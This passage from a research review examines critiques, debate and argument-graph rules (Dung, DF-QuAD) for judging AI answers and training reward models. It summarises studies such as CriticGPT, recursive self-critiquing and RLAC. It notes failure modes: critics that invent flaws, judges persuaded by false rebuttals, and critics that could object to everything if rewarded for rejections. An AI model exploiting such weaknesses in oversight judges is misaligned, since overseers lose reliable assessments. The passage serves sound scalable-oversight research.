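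This experiment comes closest of the group to comparing debate with pairwise preferences as training signals, and its results favour debate. But the evidence is indirect, because the pairwise run was a preliminary experiment on a different split of the data. Kenton and colleagues compared it with a single-solution baseline that used the same number of judgements, and never directly with debate. The preferences also came from a weak model, so human preferences might have been a better training signal.

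Mathematics also makes the comparison easy to score, because a judge swayed by anything other than the right answer has made a mistake. The warfarin replies have no answer key. Directness and tone may be part of what makes one reply better, so a judge who considers them isn't necessarily being fooled.

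## Judge experiments: critiques

A critique states what is wrong with an answer, so it is the smallest useful argument graph, with one claim that the answer is good and one attack on that claim. In the warfarin example, a1 ("B evades the question") is a critique of reply B, and a2 is a rebuttal to it. With the base scores used earlier, DF-QuAD gives c a strength of 0.20 after the critique alone, 0.44 after the rebuttal is added, and 0.64 with a3's support as well. The rest of the graph can therefore matter a lot in principle. But a critique takes much less work to collect than a graph, and if it already gives a judge most of the benefit, the rest of the graph may not be worth the extra work.

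### Flaws in summaries

In an early test by OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People then searched summaries for flaws, some of them with the help of eight model-written critiques. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw that was hard to spot, people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the critiques didn't lead people to accept many invented flaws.

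Finding flaws is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped people choose, treating the combined judgement of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly. Those written by the model gave small improvements that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

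They also tried the smallest graph as a decision rule, with no person involved. A model criticised an honest summary and a misleading one, then scored how helpful its critiques were. A summary counted as worse if there was a convincing critique against it. Sampling more critiques and keeping the best one improved the results, but they never matched the same model's direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over serious faults. In one sample, the complaint that "principals" should be "principles" scored 0.73. With that score as its base score under DF-QuAD, the complaint would lower a neutral claim from 0.5 to 0.135.

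### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. CriticGPT learned from these rankings through ordinary RLHF. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when there was no known bug, and knowing where the bug was helped them agree.

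Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on programs with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers built a search procedure that lets a developer choose a point on this trade-off, but they don't know which point is best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts achieved a better trade-off than the model alone, catching a similar number of bugs while inventing fewer. They often deleted its comments, which is a way of rebutting them.

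CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second annotator working without critiques did so for 6% of answers rated flawless. The gap partly reflects selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

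In the experiment closest to a pairwise preference, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues had needed many attempts to find wrong solutions that could fool people, and the critic, which got one attempt per solution, couldn't spot the bugs either. The researchers never trained a model on the improved labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own.

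### One critique or a full debate

The May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues measures how much a critique helps a judge that is weaker than the model it assesses. Its main result, given in the previous section, was a gain over consultancy in three of five pairs of models. The study used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. Hidden tests determined whether a program was correct, and a puzzle answer had to match the correct grid exactly.

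The table below converts the study's error counts into accuracy. The last column applies Dung's rule to the smallest graph instead of using a judge, so an answer fails whenever the critic objects to it.

| Critic and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Reject if critic objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash (logic) | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
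| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 (logic) | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B (code) | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B (code) | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Between 60% and 74% of the answers were right, so a judge that approved everything would have an accuracy in that range. The study therefore reports macro F1, which shows the same pattern. Where critics helped, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. It was also cheaper. For the larger Qwen pair, judging an answer cost about 2 cents with one critique and about 6 cents with a full debate.

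The accuracy in the last column is within about two points of the accuracy of the judge who read the critique. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of transcripts with a critic and found that, in the three pairs that gained, judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts rather than simply repeating the critic's opinion. Even so, these judges were only about as accurate as the automatic rule. Their checking would matter much more if a developer rewarded the critic for getting answers rejected, because the critic could then object to every answer and the automatic rule would reject them all.

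Some of the critique's benefit depended on the judge being weak and on how it was prompted. For the larger Qwen pair, a critique raised macro F1 from 0.66 to 0.85. Without a critique, the same judge scored 0.75 with a simpler prompt, and a judge as large as the critic scored 0.80. With a critique, both still scored about 0.85. A developer should therefore try a better judge or prompt before adding a critic.

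The researchers did not train a model on any of these verdicts, so the study can't show whether the gain in accuracy would carry over to training.

### What a rebuttal can fix

A critic can miss a real flaw or report one that doesn't exist. A rebuttal can correct only the second mistake, because when the critic endorses a wrong answer, the graph contains no attack to rebut.

In the May 2026 study, the critics' errors were mostly missed flaws. They endorsed 22% to 53% of the wrong answers. Four of the five critics objected to a correct answer in only 0.8% to 3.5% of all cases, while the weakest, Qwen3.5-35B, did so in 10.7%. For those four, even perfect rebuttals could have raised the accuracy in the last column by at most 3.5 points, which probably explains much of why rebuttals added so little.

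The weakest critic left more room for improvement, because a third of its objections were to correct answers. Rebuttals changed the judge's verdict on 132 of 988 problems, 104 of them towards approval. But the error rate fell by only 0.2 points, so the judge became more lenient without getting better at telling good rebuttals from bad ones.

Two of the published transcripts show why an explicit rule might not have helped. In one, a critic tracing a correct program by hand skipped a line that lowers a counter and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated the same trace. Dung's rule would restore the answer if the graph recorded the proposer's reply as a one-way attack on the critique. If the critic's repetition counted as an attack on that reply, the two would attack each other, and the grounded extension would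 leave the answer out.

In the other transcript, the program was wrong. Given an input of 0, it printed 4 instead of 1, and the critic named that input. The judge incorrectly replied that the program treats 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence. In a graph, the judge's invented special case would be a rebuttal that defeats the critique, so the rule would also accept the wrong program unless someone checked the rebuttal by running the program or reading it carefully.

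Invented objections were more common for code than for grid puzzles. The researchers suggest that a false trace of a program can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program, while a false rule about a grid has to fit several worked examples to be convincing. Some objections to code that seem invented may also be correct, because the tests used to check the programs can be faulty. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems.

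### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a second level more directly in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They proposed that judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as checking a proof can be easier than finding it. Thirty-two graduates worked on exam questions at three levels. At the first they answered the question, at the next they compared two people's answers and gave a verdict, and at the last they read two such comparisons and gave a verdict on those. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91%.

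Each level builds on more people's work, so a fairer baseline is a vote among enough people at the level below to match the total effort. In mathematics, a vote among people who had compared answers scored 87%. Across all five exams, critiques of critiques beat such votes by an average of 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. Most of the apparent gain from the second level could therefore come from the extra effort.

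The results were weaker when models wrote the critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people who compared two answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model were right 68.8% of the time. Adding the model's critiques of those answers raised this to 70.3%, and adding its critiques of the critiques lowered it to 65.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy also rose after the first set of critiques and fell after the second, in both mathematics and English. Each of these differences amounts to a few questions, and Wen and colleagues found that the models of the time were poor at critiquing critiques. Newer models may do better, but these results give little support for building deeper graphs.

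### Critics trained against a checker

*RLAC* goes further than these studies by training on the outcome of critiques. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic learns to name the one requirement that an answer is most likely to fail, such as a particular date in a biography. An outside checker then settles whether the answer meets it. If the answer fails, the critic earns 1 and the answer earns 0. Otherwise the answer earns 1. The answering model $\pi^g$ and the critic $\pi^c$ therefore play against each other:

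$$\max_{\pi^g}\,\min_{\pi^c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if answer $a$ to prompt $s$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. An ideal critic finds any fault that exists, so only an answer with no faults can score well. The method then trains the answering model with DPO, using passing answers as winners and failing answers as losers. It still trains on pairwise preferences, but it computes them from a single checked attack instead of asking an annotator.

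This allows comparison with ordinary scalar reward models, which output only a number. The biography column gives the share of stated facts that were correct in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. The code column averages nine benchmark scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training signal | Biographies | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.653 | 50.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 0.723 | 49.1 |
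| Checking every fact, or running all the tests | 0.867 | 52.3 |
| One critique, then a check | 0.889 | 53.2 |

The critic's advantage over checking everything is small, but it needed far fewer checks, about 77,000 instead of 439,000 for the biographies. The gap between the critic and the scalar reward model is less informative. In the biography test, the same Wikipedia-based checker tested the critic's claims and scored the final results, and the reward model had no access to it. The code comparison is somewhat fairer because its reward model had learned from about 300,000 preference pairs built from the same collection of problems, but only the critic had its claims tested during training.

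The checker seems essential. With random verdicts in place of the checker's, a smaller Qwen model ended up slightly less accurate than before training (0.607 against 0.619). Training the critic also mattered. With a frozen critic, the smaller model scored 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached with a trained critic, but it did so by saying less, giving 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. In the code experiment, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, as the answering model learned to avoid the flaws the critic looked for.

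### Reward models that write a critique

A reward model can also write its own critique before giving a score. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a trade-off between scalar reward models, which are efficient and stable but hard to interpret, and written judgements, which are easier to inspect but take more compute the longer they are. *IRPM* (2026) trains a model to write a critique and a score for one answer at a time. For each recorded preference, it samples several critiques and scores for both the winning and losing answers, then computes the reward by comparing the two groups of scores. The reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. The Alibaba team found, using human comments, that models often pick the right answer for a reason that doesn't match the annotator's.

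Evidence that critiques improve the scores themselves is mixed. In the HelpSteer2 experiment described earlier, the model trained by imitation to write a justification before scoring did worse than the Bradley-Terry model. Later work relies more on reinforcement learning. *RefCritic* (2025) found that imitation alone didn't produce thorough critics of mathematical solutions. Rewarding critics for a correct verdict and for helping another model fix the solution worked better.

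The choice of starting model makes comparisons difficult. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the starting model for its scalar reward model, could not be trained successfully as a critique-writing one. Training succeeded only with a model that already reasoned before answering. A difference between the two reward models could therefore come from the starting models as much as from the critiques.

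Better critiques don't automatically make a better reward. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise each step of its own reasoning. Rewarding accurate critiques raised the share of faulty steps the model caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, with GPT-5 mini deciding which steps were faulty. Using the critiques as a reward for each step produced no robust gain.

### When a rebuttal should restore the answer

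A critique alone doesn't specify how a rebuttal should affect its weight, so a judge may disregard a rebutted critique or still hold it against the answer. An argument graph makes the rule explicit. Under Dung's semantics, a successful rebuttal restores the answer completely, while under DF-QuAD it restores part of the answer's strength.

Some training methods include an informal version of such a rule. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs and adds a second check on whether those faults are real. Its developers say this greatly reduced the number of invented faults. This is the closest case to improving training by attacking critiques, although the second check improves the verifier and doesn't compute a verdict from a graph. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) filters the critiques that a weak model writes for a stronger one. It keeps a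 critique only if the stronger model's revised answer is correct and the critique was relevant and useful. A correct answer isn't enough because a capable model can fix its answer despite a vague critique.

*ReCrit* (2026) addresses the opposite danger, that a model abandons a correct answer when someone criticises it. Its reward depends on the answer's correctness both before and after the criticism. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same whether the model was right all along or corrected a mistake.

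None of these studies compares an explicit rule with a judge's own reading of the same critiques and rebuttals. They also mostly use tasks where any real flaw makes the answer wrong. A program with a bug fails its tests, so the only useful rebuttal is that the bug doesn't exist. In the warfarin example, B does evade the question, and the rebuttal (a2) is that this matters less than the danger of A's answer. A checker like the one in *RLAC* would confirm the evasion and fail B. A rule for rebuttals should be most useful for answers like B, whose faults are real but outweighed, and experiments on code can't measure that benefit.

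Researchers could at least test the rule with little extra work on problems that have answer keys. Elasky and colleagues have released their saved debates, so researchers could have the same judge score each objection and each reply separately, then use a semantics to combine the scores. If the resulting verdicts were no more accurate than the judge's original ones, even for the weakest critic, the rule would be of little use on problems of this kind.
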